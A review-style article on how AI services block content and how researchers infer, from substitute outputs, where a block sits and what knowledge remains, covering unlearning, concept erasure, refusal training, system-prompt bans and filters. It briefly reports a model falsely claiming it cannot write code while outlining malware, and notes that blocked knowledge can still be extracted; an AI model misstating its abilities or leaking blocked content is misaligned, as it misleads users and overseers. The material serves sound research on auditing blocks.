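# What AI Models Produce in Place of Blocked Content, and What It Shows About the Block

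## How content is blocked and what a substitute output is

Companies that offer AI models keep them from producing certain content, such as instructions for making weapons, sexual images of real people, copyrighted characters and, in some countries, political facts. A block is any measure that does this, wherever in the system it operates. When content is blocked, the model or service usually produces some other text, image or message in its place, called the substitute output. People who study a block without access to the developer's records often have little other evidence.

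In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied how 14 language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) respond to the request "Tell me about" followed by a politician's name. They describe several ways a model can fail to answer. The user may get a software error that reads "Blocked for safety reasons", or a stock sentence saying that the model can't discuss this topic and proposing to talk about something else. The user may also get an apology that seems written for that request, saying that the model has no access to data on people but can offer general information. Or the model may produce a fluent biography with a significant omission, such as a life of Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide.

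The error looks like it comes from software around the model, since a language model writes text and doesn't throw exceptions. The stock sentence is slightly weaker evidence of the same thing. Noels and colleagues assume that both come from a moderation rule outside the model, and that the composed apology comes from the model's own training. These assumptions are reasonable but unproven. It is much harder to tell why the biography leaves out the accusations. The developer may have trained the model to avoid them, or they may have been missing from the texts it learned from. It's also possible that nothing was blocked and the short answer just covered other things.

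### Where a block can sit

The earliest place to block content is the training data, from which a developer can remove texts on a subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used a classifier to remove medical passages from web text, then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that store what a model has learned) on the rest. The largest models scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. On medical articles, the most thoroughly filtered one did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When asked ordinary health questions, the filtered models gave circular answers, repeated themselves or wrote fluent falsehoods, such as that bone cysts are a type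 of bacteria.

Leaving material out of a model's training data doesn't always leave much of a gap in what the model can do. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model still solved 81% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. A gap can also arise without any decision by the developer, when the training texts have already been censored. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese.

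A developer can block content by changing a trained model's weights. For language models this is usually called unlearning, and it aims to stop the model from giving out chosen information. For image generators it is called concept erasure, and it aims to stop the generator from drawing a chosen object, person or style. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a model, unlike a database, has no entry for a fact that someone could look up and delete. A developer can remove a document's influence by training a new model without it, but for today's large models this is often prohibitively expensive. Most unlearning methods for generative AI therefore only make the unwanted output less likely, which is less than the name suggests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, separates methods meant to remove knowledge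 from methods meant to suppress it. Suppression can act on the input, on the model's internal state, or on the scores that the model gives to possible next words.

Developers can block content in an image model by changing different parts of it. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) sorts the methods by whether they alter the component that reads the prompt, the component that links the prompt's words to regions of the picture, or the network that forms the picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) also includes methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene only while an image is forming.

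Refusal training also changes the weights, but it uses examples or rewards to teach the model to decline certain requests in its own words. It doesn't target the knowledge itself, and Rathi and Radford give this as the reason people can still extract that knowledge afterwards.

Blocking content with an instruction in the prompt takes even less intervention, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Many services add hidden text, called the system prompt, to whatever the user types, and this text may include an instruction to avoid a subject. The operator can rewrite the instruction without any training. Bogen and colleagues call such mechanisms generally imprecise.

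The last method is an external filter, a separate program that checks the request before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the user, and stops or replaces what it flags. The model is unchanged. If the filter stops the request, the model never runs, so the message the user sees contains no information about the model. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to keep him out of a service, so the service as a whole still holds information about Spiderman even if a developer has removed it from the model.

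A service can combine all of these measures. The user then sees the effect of whichever one determined the response, and may see no sign of the others.

### How the models produce an output

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Refusal training makes the opening words of a refusal more probable. Because each token is still drawn at random, the wording of a trained refusal varies, and occasionally the model doesn't refuse. An operator can reduce the randomness until the same request always produces the same reply, but different requests will still tend to produce different sentences, so a sentence repeated letter for letter across unrelated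 requests suggests a stored message rather than text the model generated.

Most of the research on concept erasure concerns diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. Xie and colleagues describe the two halves of the process. In training, the developer takes a real image and adds random noise in many small steps. If x(t) is the image after t steps and β(t) is a small number fixed in advance, each step is

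x(t) = √(1 − β(t)) · x(t−1) + √β(t) · noise

until nothing of the image is left. A neural network learns to look at a noisy image and predict the noise in it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network what part of it is noise, takes some of that away, and repeats. The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns its words into lists of numbers; at every step each region of the emerging picture draws on the words most relevant to it.

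How strongly the prompt steers the picture depends on a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the description of the image, at random intervals, with an empty marker. The same network thus learned to predict noise with a description, ε(x, c), and without one, ε(x). When making a picture, the program computes both and combines them:

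ε̃ = ε(x) + γ · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

(Ho and Salimans write this as (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x), where γ = 1 + w.) The bracketed term, ε(x, c) − ε(x), is the difference that the prompt makes. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction to the subject, describes it as the local sensitivity of the prediction to the prompt. When γ is 0, the program ignores the prompt, and when γ is 1, it uses the prediction made with the prompt unchanged. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference, which can make pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains.

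If the bracketed term is zero, the prompt has no effect. The program still removes noise and produces a plausible picture, because the prediction without a prompt is enough to draw one. It doesn't stop or return static. An erasure method can change the bracketed term so that the word "dog" no longer steers the model toward dogs, even though the model could still draw them (guidance-based avoidance). Alternatively, it can make dogs an unlikely result under any input (destruction-based removal). Either way, a user who asks for a dog gets a plausible picture of something else.

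### Three questions about an output

An investigator may want to learn from a substitute output where the block sits and whether the measure redirected the request or removed the model's ability to produce the content. The investigator may also want to learn about residual knowledge, which is information about the blocked content that the model still holds but doesn't normally show.

Knowing whether a block redirects or removes content isn't enough to tell how much the model still knows about the subject. Removal can be partial, as Moonshot's figures suggest, and a block can redirect a model that never learned much about the subject. The block's location doesn't settle the question either, because an external filter works the same way whether or not the model knows the subject.

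People most often report that the forbidden content did not appear, but this alone settles none of the three. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) applied several erasure methods to one image generator and prompted the resulting models for the erased concepts in plain words. A classifier found the concept in 4.4% of images after a method that edits the links between words and picture, and in 0.6% after a method that directly lowers the concept's likelihood. By this measure, both methods had worked. Lu and colleagues then ran a test designed to bring out whatever remained, and the concept appeared in 71.2% of images from the first model but still only 0.6% from the second.

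A coherent picture of something else doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept either. Lu and colleagues observe that researchers commonly take such a picture to show that the erasure succeeded, because a diffusion model also draws something coherent when given a meaningless prompt like "asdf hjasfk". A model that has no concept of a dog would respond to "dog" in about the same way, but so would a model that can still draw dogs perfectly well and has only lost the connection between the word and the animal.

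Content may also be missing or wrong with no block involved. Noels and colleagues examined 156,486 answers about political figures and classed 3.3% as refusals and 8.8% as hallucinations, meaning that the model made things up. Anyone who treats every false biography as evidence of a block will therefore mistake many ordinary errors for blocks.

Content that appears in an output also does not always come from knowledge stored in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data that excluded texts related to biological threats. The models lacked this knowledge but could use it when it was included in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a developer retrains a model without one person's records. If a user then enters that person's address and age, the model can still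 disclose their state of health by inferring it from what it has learned about similar people.

### The rule of inference

All this suggests a rule: an output is evidence for one kind of block only so far as it is likelier under that kind than under the others. "No block at all" belongs among the others. In the notation of probability, for two candidate explanations A and B,

P(A | output) / P(B | output) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(output | A) / P(output | B)]

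The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the output. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it. The output affects the odds only through the last factor, the likelihood ratio. When that ratio is 1, even a striking output leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an investigator thinks an external filter and refusal training are equally probable, then gets an identical sentence in reply to twenty unrelated requests. If a filter would produce this result 90% of the time and refusal training 1% of the time (invented numbers), the odds are now 90 to 1 for the filter. The investigator still hasn't learned whether the model knows the blocked facts, because the filter would send the same sentence either way, and another thousand requests would not help. A picture of something other than the requested dog is even weaker evidence. Avoidance, removal and an unintelligible prompt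 all make it likely, so it barely changes the odds between them. Only a finer detail, such as whether the same replacement appears each time, could change them much.

Counterintuitively, a refusal can be evidence that a model lacks knowledge rather than that it is withholding it. Rathi and Radford gave their filtered and unfiltered models the same training in refusing health questions, and the models that had learned from text with the medical words blanked out refused about twice as often as the unfiltered ones. Between those two models, a refusal favours ignorance by a ratio of roughly 2 to 1. Another version of the filtering left the words visible but didn't train the model to predict them. Those models refused slightly less often than the unfiltered ones, so in that comparison a refusal slightly favours the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford could measure these rates because they had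 built all the models. An outsider studying a commercial service has to estimate them from models whose blocks are known, and hope that the service behaves similarly.

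## Collecting substitute outputs

To apply this rule, an investigator needs to know how often a model would produce the same output with no block or with a different block. One reply can't show that, so the investigator has to send several versions of the request, each many times.

### Which requests to compare

An instruction is the easiest block to experiment with, because anyone can write one. Suppose a chatbot is told to describe an arctic environment without mentioning polar bears, and it writes a page about seals and sea ice. The instruction may have made no difference, since many arctic descriptions don't mention bears. Sending the same request repeatedly without the instruction shows how often the chatbot mentions bears when it is allowed to.

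The investigator should also ask for polar bears directly. If they rarely appear even then, their absence under the ban is poor evidence that the ban did anything. If they do appear, the replies can serve as a baseline for judging smaller effects.

A ban on something irrelevant, such as flowers, serves as another control, because any ban might make the model more cautious or change the length of its answers. Only the difference between outputs under the two bans is specific to polar bears.

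An outsider usually can't change what a commercial service blocks, but can compare its replies on the suspect subject with its replies on other subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses this design to ask whether Chinese models refuse political requests in particular or just refuse more in general. It takes 58 political and 58 non-political harmful requests with a similar spread of severity, and compares four Chinese models with four American ones. The quantity of interest is

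(political − non-political refusal rate, Chinese models) − (political − non-political refusal rate, American models)

which is zero if the Chinese models refuse more of everything by the same amount. Eight models are not many. There are 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four, so even the most extreme result possible would come up in one of 70 arbitrary divisions.

Asking a model about something that doesn't exist shows how it responds when there is nothing to know. *HalluLens* (2025), a test of how often language models make things up, includes 8,000 requests about nonexistent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, with names made by mixing real ones. Llama 3.1 405B wrote as if the thing existed in 11% of cases, and Mistral 7B in 95%. If Mistral invents an account of a real event, it could therefore easily be because it doesn't know about the event, but this explanation is less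 likely for Llama. The Gemma models refused to discuss both invented and real medicines, so their refusals don't show whether they know a particular drug. Similarly, some of the replies that Noels and colleagues had counted as refusals only stated that the model didn't know the politician. Asking about an invented politician would show how often each model replies this way when there is nobody to know.

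The most direct comparison is with the same model without the block, where that is available. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. The company's models had started using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded this while training a "Nerdy" personality. GPT-5.5 still did it when employees tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so the company added an instruction against it and published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. Anyone could then run the same model with and without the instruction, and any systematic difference in output had to come from the instruction.

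For most commercial services outsiders have no such pair, and they fall back on models from other companies. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. On questions in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the American ones at most 2.8%. (The 2.8% belonged to a version of Llama 2 known as "uncensored", so a model's name doesn't guarantee that it never refuses.)

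But these models differ in more than censorship, including their training text and funding. Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, and found that the language of the question mattered much less than where the model came from. This suggests that censored Chinese training text isn't the whole explanation. The gap between the two groups was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were simply less capable. Pan and Xu still caution that this kind of comparison can't establish that government regulation caused the refusals.

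### How many times to ask

Because a language model draws its tokens at random, the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at four settings of the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Between 5% and 12% got mixed results even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token and the replies should never vary. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how the graphics chips calculate and partly to errors by the model that labelled the replies.

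If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every try misses it. A behaviour with a rate of 5% shows up in 10 tries only 40% of the time. In 60 tries it shows up 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching a behaviour takes about 3/p tries, so a 1% behaviour needs about 300. If a behaviour never appears in 60 tries, its rate is probably below 5%, but it could well be 1% or 2%.

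Rare replies can be the most informative. A model that usually denies a censored event may occasionally describe it truthfully, and an investigator who stops after ten tries may well miss this. Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in 3% of replies.

Finding out what a model usually does takes fewer tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. With three replies, agreement at the higher temperatures reached about 95%.

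The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of showing the behaviour, but that chance differs between requests. A behaviour might have an overall rate of 5% because one request in twenty always triggers it. Someone who picked one of the other nineteen could repeat it 60 times, or 6,000, without seeing the behaviour. Larsen's results also varied between requests in this way. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies fell into the same category, but this was true of none of the self-harm requests.

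An investigator describing a block in general should therefore spread the tries over many requests. For *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) collected 16 replies to each of 2,500 prompts that banned a word. Rana estimated the uncertainty of the results by repeatedly drawing random sets of prompts rather than of individual replies, because replies to the same prompt are not independent evidence.

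### What to record

The investigator should save the full text of every reply, including punctuation, because identical wording suggests a stored message. Errors and empty replies should be saved too. In the rare cases where nothing came back, Pan and Xu counted a refusal. Saving the exact text lets anyone categorize the replies later, and do so again if someone disputes the result. The results can depend on which model labels the replies. When Larsen used two models to label the same Llama replies, 32% of requests had mixed results under one model's labels and 27% under the other's.

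The record of each reply also needs to include the temperature, any instructions the investigator added, and how the request reached the model. Noels and colleagues found a clearly higher refusal rate in Gemini's user interface than in the other systems they tested, and attributed this to safety filters. They also found that the language of the request affected models differently. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, whereas Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese.

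The date and model version matter because developers change their blocks. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. It refused 10% of the questions asked in Chinese, while the three Chinese models released later refused between 32% and 60%. The models come from different companies, so the rules may not explain the difference, but readers need the release dates to consider that possibility.

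Earlier questions in a conversation can also influence later replies. Pan and Xu shuffled the order of their questions in each conversation to spread this influence evenly. Starting a new conversation for every request avoids it.

### How well instructions work as blocks

What an instruction does to the output depends on how strongly the model was inclined to produce the banned content in the first place. Rana measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with questions that have one natural answer, such as the capital of France. For each question Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give that answer if allowed to, and then banned the word. The model broke the ban with a probability of roughly

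1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

or about 5% for a word that it would hardly ever have used and 45% for one that it was certain to use. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve.

Rana also examined where in the model the ban takes effect. The model passes text through 28 layers in turn, each of which revises the lists of numbers (activations) that represent the text. With or without the ban, the banned word became probable only in the last six layers. For words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the probability ended at 0.86 on average when the ban failed, but peaked and then fell to 0.22 when the ban worked. When Rana replaced late activations in the successful cases with those from a run without the ban, the probability rose again, by up to 0.38. The ban therefore seems to act in the late layers, suppressing a word the model would otherwise have produced.

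Rana found that the model attended more to the banned word than to the words "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't be what makes a ban fail. Substitute outputs need the same comparison. An investigator who looks for a supposed sign of blocking only in blocked replies will not notice if it is just as common in other replies.

A ban might backfire. The idea comes from a 1987 experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought harder to avoid. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open language models and found that "do not mention X" often made X more probable. The effect varied a lot between models, and in GPT-OSS-20B it was minimal or reversed. But the neutral prompts used for comparison left out the whole instruction,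 including the word X. Language models tend to repeat words already in the prompt, so part of the increase may come from mentioning X rather than from banning it. Rana, who studied a different model, found that naming the word in a ban raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so backfiring happened but was not the usual outcome.

### The white bear study

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked what remains of a concept when a model obeys an instruction not to mention it. For each of 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, they wrote eight requests likely to bring the concept to mind, such as "Describe an arctic environment". They gave all 136 requests to Llama 3.1 8B under five conditions, then scored how close in meaning each reply was to the concept.

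| Condition | Instruction added to the context | Replies analysed | Replies naming the concept | Mean similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | 408 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Mention | Include white bear | 408 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Direct ban | Do not mention white bear | 375 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Indirect ban | Do not mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal | 380 | 0% | 0.282 |
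| Unrelated ban | Do not mention flowers | 408 | 12.3% | 0.299 |

Both bans on the concept appear to have worked perfectly, yet the replies were still slightly closer to the concept than replies to the context alone. For the direct ban, the average difference in similarity between matched pairs was 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021), or 0.23 times the standard deviation of the differences (Cohen's d). If the differences follow a bell curve, the reply under the ban was closer to the concept in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Asking for the concept raised the similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

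Ramnauth and Scassellati illustrate the drift with self-harm. When they told models not to mention it, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. But the contexts were meant to bring self-harm to mind, so they may draw the same advice without a ban. Judging the ban's effect requires comparing these replies with replies to the same contexts without it.

The figure of zero is also less impressive than it looks, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded replies that named the concept when they analyzed the two bans. The direct ban has 33 fewer replies than the 408 in the other conditions, and the indirect ban has 28 fewer. If the exclusion accounts for all of these missing replies, the model named the concept in about 8% of replies under the direct ban and about 7% under the indirect one, compared with 10% with no ban. The bans would then have had little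 effect, and the zeros would result from the exclusion.

A further doubt is that replies under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, were closer to the original concept than replies under a ban on the concept itself, by 0.0115 in matched pairs. Compared with the bare context, the unrelated ban raised similarity about twice as much as the direct ban did, which fits the explanation that any prohibition shifts the text a little. However, Ramnauth and Scassellati kept the replies that named the concept under the unrelated ban, which raised its similarity score. The same unevenness affects the comparison with the bare context, where it works against their finding. Scoring every reply in every condition would remove this problem, but 17 concepts would still be a small sample, and the drift was stronger for some, such as knives and passwords, than for others.

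### What the probe detected

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to score, from 0 to 1, whether a concept is present. The training data were sentences containing the concept and similar sentences without it. When they averaged the activations over the whole text, the difference between the direct ban and the bare context was largest at layer 1, where the score was 0.79 under the ban and 0.16 for the bare context. The indirect ban gave a similar result in two other models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. In Gemma, the score averaged across layers was 0.13 for the bare context, 0.54 under the indirect ban and 0.71 when the prompt asked for the concept.

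They conclude that a banned concept remains detectable inside the model, but generally less so than a requested one. The result therefore falls short of a full white bear effect, in which a ban would make the concept more prominent than a request does. Some parts of the model did attend more to the concept's words under a ban than under a request, although average attention was slightly lower.

A simpler explanation of the scores is that the probe was detecting words in the prompt. "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", and a classifier trained to detect white bears should respond to them. One of the paper's results supports this. When Ramnauth and Scassellati applied the probe only to the words associated with the concept, the score at layer 0 was 0.802 under both the ban and the request. Layer 0 is the input, before the model has processed anything, so the score there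 can't reflect an effort to suppress the concept.

The results for the last token of the text point the same way. At layer 3, the probe gave 0.67 under the ban, 0.37 when the prompt asked for the concept and 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention it. Word order is a likelier explanation for these scores than the possibility that asking for white bears makes a model represent them less than not mentioning them. The ban ends with the name of the concept, while the sample request ends with "in the description", so the last token may have been closer to the name under the ban.

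The indirect ban rules out a match on the exact words but not on their meaning, so it only partly answers this objection. Ramnauth and Scassellati regard it as an answer because it never names the concept. But it still describes the concept, and a probe that has learned to recognise white bears may well respond to a large white mammal in the Arctic.

A prompt that mentions white bears in passing, without asking for them or banning them, would settle whether the mention or the ban raises the score, provided the probe is applied only to the reply. If the score is as high as under the ban, the mention explains it. A higher score under the ban would mean that the ban itself keeps the concept active.

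Even if the probe is applied only to the reply, the comparison still needs a control prompt that mentions the banned word in passing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude models copied out a sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In most models, activations measured only during the reply represented the word more strongly than a baseline of other words, even under the instruction not to think about it, though less strongly than under the instruction to think about it. The paper's explanation is that the parts of a model that draw on earlier text probably carry forward some trace of every word. A ban on a word would therefore leave a trace, as would any other mention of it.

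There is some evidence that a ban can do more than this. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model questions together with their answers and had it write out reasoning that leads from one to the other. In one condition they told it not to reveal the answer until the end. They then measured how much the reasoning depended on the answer by computing, at each token,

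H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)

and averaging over the text. H is the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next, so a large difference means that seeing the answer settles much of what the model writes. The instruction made the reasoning share fewer words with the answer but depend on it more. The answer was in the prompt in both conditions, so its mere presence can't explain the increase. The model did have to reach the answer eventually, however, and a ban that covers the whole reply may work differently.

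## Cataloguing substitute outputs

A few hundred saved replies are hard to compare until someone sorts them. Social scientists sort texts with a codebook, a document that defines each label and explains how to treat doubtful cases. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends including examples of each label and enough detail for any coder, human or model, to label a given text in about the same way. If a language model does the coding, the codebook should also contain its prompt and settings, because the same prompt can give different results with another model.

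### Labels that leave the cause open

A codebook for substitute outputs must not assume what the investigator is trying to find out. If coders label replies "censored" because they look censored, the number of replies with that label cannot serve as evidence of censorship. Labels should describe only what a reader can see in the output or check against other sources.

Some labels already in use fail this test. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) lists "feigned ignorance" among the ways that models evade questions. A model that knows nothing about an event and a model trained to deny knowing about it can write the same sentence, so a coder can't tell whether the ignorance is feigned. The label "claims not to know" fits both cases. The paper also classes as "feigned ignorance" a reply about Tiananmen Square in 1989 that describes New Year celebrations with 5,000 lanterns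 and leaves out the protests. That reply doesn't claim ignorance of anything, so it would belong under a different label in a descriptive codebook.

Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals into 16 categories by why the model refused, divided broadly into requests it can't fulfil and requests it shouldn't. One person labelled about 8,600 refusals this way, and four people labelled 500. The division is useful for their purpose, which includes auditing training examples. However, studies of a blocked model are often trying to find out whether it can't answer or merely won't. Their rule that one reply can have several labels is worth keeping.

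Neutral names matter even more when a language model does the coding, because it may rely on a label's name and ignore its definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by swapping the definitions in a codebook used to classify news reports of protests, so that "rally" had the definition of another kind of protest. Mistral 7B followed the new definitions in 11% of cases and kept to the original meanings in 56%. Further training on human-labelled examples made models reproduce the original labels more often, but didn't reliably make them follow the definitions. Mistral 7B is a small model and stronger ones may do better, but a model given the label "censorship" might well apply its own idea of censorship. One check is to repeat the coding with meaningless names, such as K1 and K2, and see how many outputs change category.

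Definitions help models label text more accurately. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He and Brandt (2026) had four open models code political events. The models' average macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights all categories equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.457 with label names alone and 0.633 with fuller guidance. But reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook changed 21% of the labels in a sample of 312 texts. An investigator should therefore keep the order fixed, or vary it to see which labels are unstable.

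### A scheme with three layers

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a detailed scheme for classifying refusals, based on linguistic research into how people decline requests. It has separate layers for what the model did, what reason it gave and how it worded the reply. They sent 200 harmful requests, from 14 categories such as violent crime, privacy and elections, to 16 models and collected 3,200 replies. Four models count twice among the 16 because they were run again with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

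In the action layer, coders decide whether the reply delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for. They ignore any stated refusal or agreement, because the rest of the reply sometimes contradicts it. They also ignore whether the reply is helpful in some other way. When a user asked one open model for the code of a malicious program, it replied that it wasn't capable of writing code, then outlined how people make such programs. Li and colleagues count this as non-compliance because the user had asked for code.

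Coders apply the other two layers only to replies that deliver nothing the user asked for. The stated reason for refusing can be ethics (the request is harmful, improper or illegal), policy (the model's rules forbid it) or incapacity, or there may be none. If a reply contains several reasons, coders choose the one closest to the words of refusal. A phrase like "As an AI" doesn't count as a reason. Coders record the reason given, whether or not it is true, so they label the reply about the malicious program as incapacity even though most language models can write some code.

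The layer on wording separates direct refusals, such as "I can't help with that", from indirect ones. It also has 11 features that can occur together, including apologies, sympathy, condemnation of the request and offers of other help. Coders who are unsure whether a feature applies leave it out.

Two of the authors independently coded 100 replies, then settled their disagreements. Li and colleagues compared the settled labels with those of GPT-5.5, which they had given the codebook and 25 worked examples, before using it to label all 3,200 replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

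κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement is high for rare labels. GPT-5.5 and the humans agreed in 96% of cases on whether an explanation came before the refusal. Explanations seldom come first, so coders who assigned the label randomly at the same low rates would have agreed about 91% of the time. Kappa is therefore only 0.55.

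| Label | Between the two humans | GPT-5.5 and humans | Claude Opus 4.8 and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.848 |
| Reason | 1.000 | 0.860 | 0.808 |
| Direct or indirect refusal | 0.820 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Sympathy | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Apology | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| Offer of other help | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.942 |
| Condemnation of the request | 0.970 | 0.791 | 0.880 |
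| Mention of being an AI or having a role | 1.000 | 0.708 | 0.647 |
| General moral principle | 1.000 | 0.648 | 1.000 |
| Praise or agreement | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.489 |
| Other help actually given ("executed alternative") | 0.959 | 0.605 | 0.780 |
| Better course recommended ("normative suggestion") | 1.000 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| Explanation before the refusal | 1.000 | 0.552 | −0.019 |

(The remaining feature, hedging, has no kappa between the humans because neither of them found any.)

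The two humans agreed almost perfectly, but they were both authors and had discussed the scheme after each of three rounds of practice coding, so they may share an understanding that the written codebook doesn't convey. New coders would probably agree less. The results for the label for recommending a better course also suggest this, since the humans never disagreed about it but both models applied it poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 found 6 of the 20 cases and labelled the other 14 as offering or giving other help. That mistake is understandable, because advice to have an honest conversation instead of manipulating someone also offers an alternative.

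Differences between models on the less reliable labels should be interpreted cautiously. Qwen3-32B recommended a better course in 48% of its refusals, and in 61% with reasoning switched on, but GPT-5.5 got this label wrong for about one in five test replies. The labels for action, reason and apology are much more reliable.

Blocks can also affect the models that code the replies. Claude Opus 4.8 returned no labels for five of the 100 test replies because a content filter intervened, and GPT-5.5 refused to code about 0.5% of the full set. The five cases involved requests about malware, toxic gas and armed drones, so they were not a random sample. Investigators should list such cases as missing or have a person code them.

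### What the refusals looked like

The model refused 77% of requests, giving the user nothing they had asked for. It complied fully with 17% and partly with 4%, and a safety filter returned an error for the other 2%. Li and colleagues exclude the errors from further analysis because their classification scheme covers only replies in the model's own words. Nine in ten refusals were direct. Ethics was the stated reason in 70% of refusals, policy in 6% and incapacity in 1%, while 23% gave no reason.

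The stated reasons for refusing the same requests varied greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o cited ethics in 8% of its refusals, and its later GPT-5.3 did so in 87%. OpenAI probably trained the newer model to explain itself, rather than changing its grounds for blocking these requests that much. If so, the stated reasons reflect the style of the training more than why the block exists.

GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models, which are older than the others, mostly refused without giving a reason and used fixed templates. Of GPT-4o's 144 refusals of this type, 72% were "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Others added only a "but" or began with a sympathetic phrase. Llama 3.1 8B usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request."

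Apologies have almost disappeared from the refusals of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The companies' models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0–4%. Searching for "sorry" would therefore find most of GPT-4o's refusals but miss nearly all of GPT-5.3's. The trend doesn't hold for every company. The Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, never apologised, while the newer Qwen3-32B did so in 61% of its refusals.

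The subject of the request also affects the wording. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most sympathy and the least condemnation, though about 40% of them still condemned the request. A model given more of these requests would look gentler than it is, so comparisons of wording should use the same requests for every model. The patterns were otherwise stable. When Li and colleagues later collected new replies from 13 of the models to a partly different set of requests, the rates of the wording features changed by 3.4 percentage points on average.

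### Outputs that need other labels

A catalogue meant to help locate a block needs to include filter errors. They are only 2% overall, but leaving them out matters more for some services than for others. Of the 58 errors, 19 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 from Grok 4.20, while the open models had none. For Gemini, errors account for about 15% of its combined errors and refusals.

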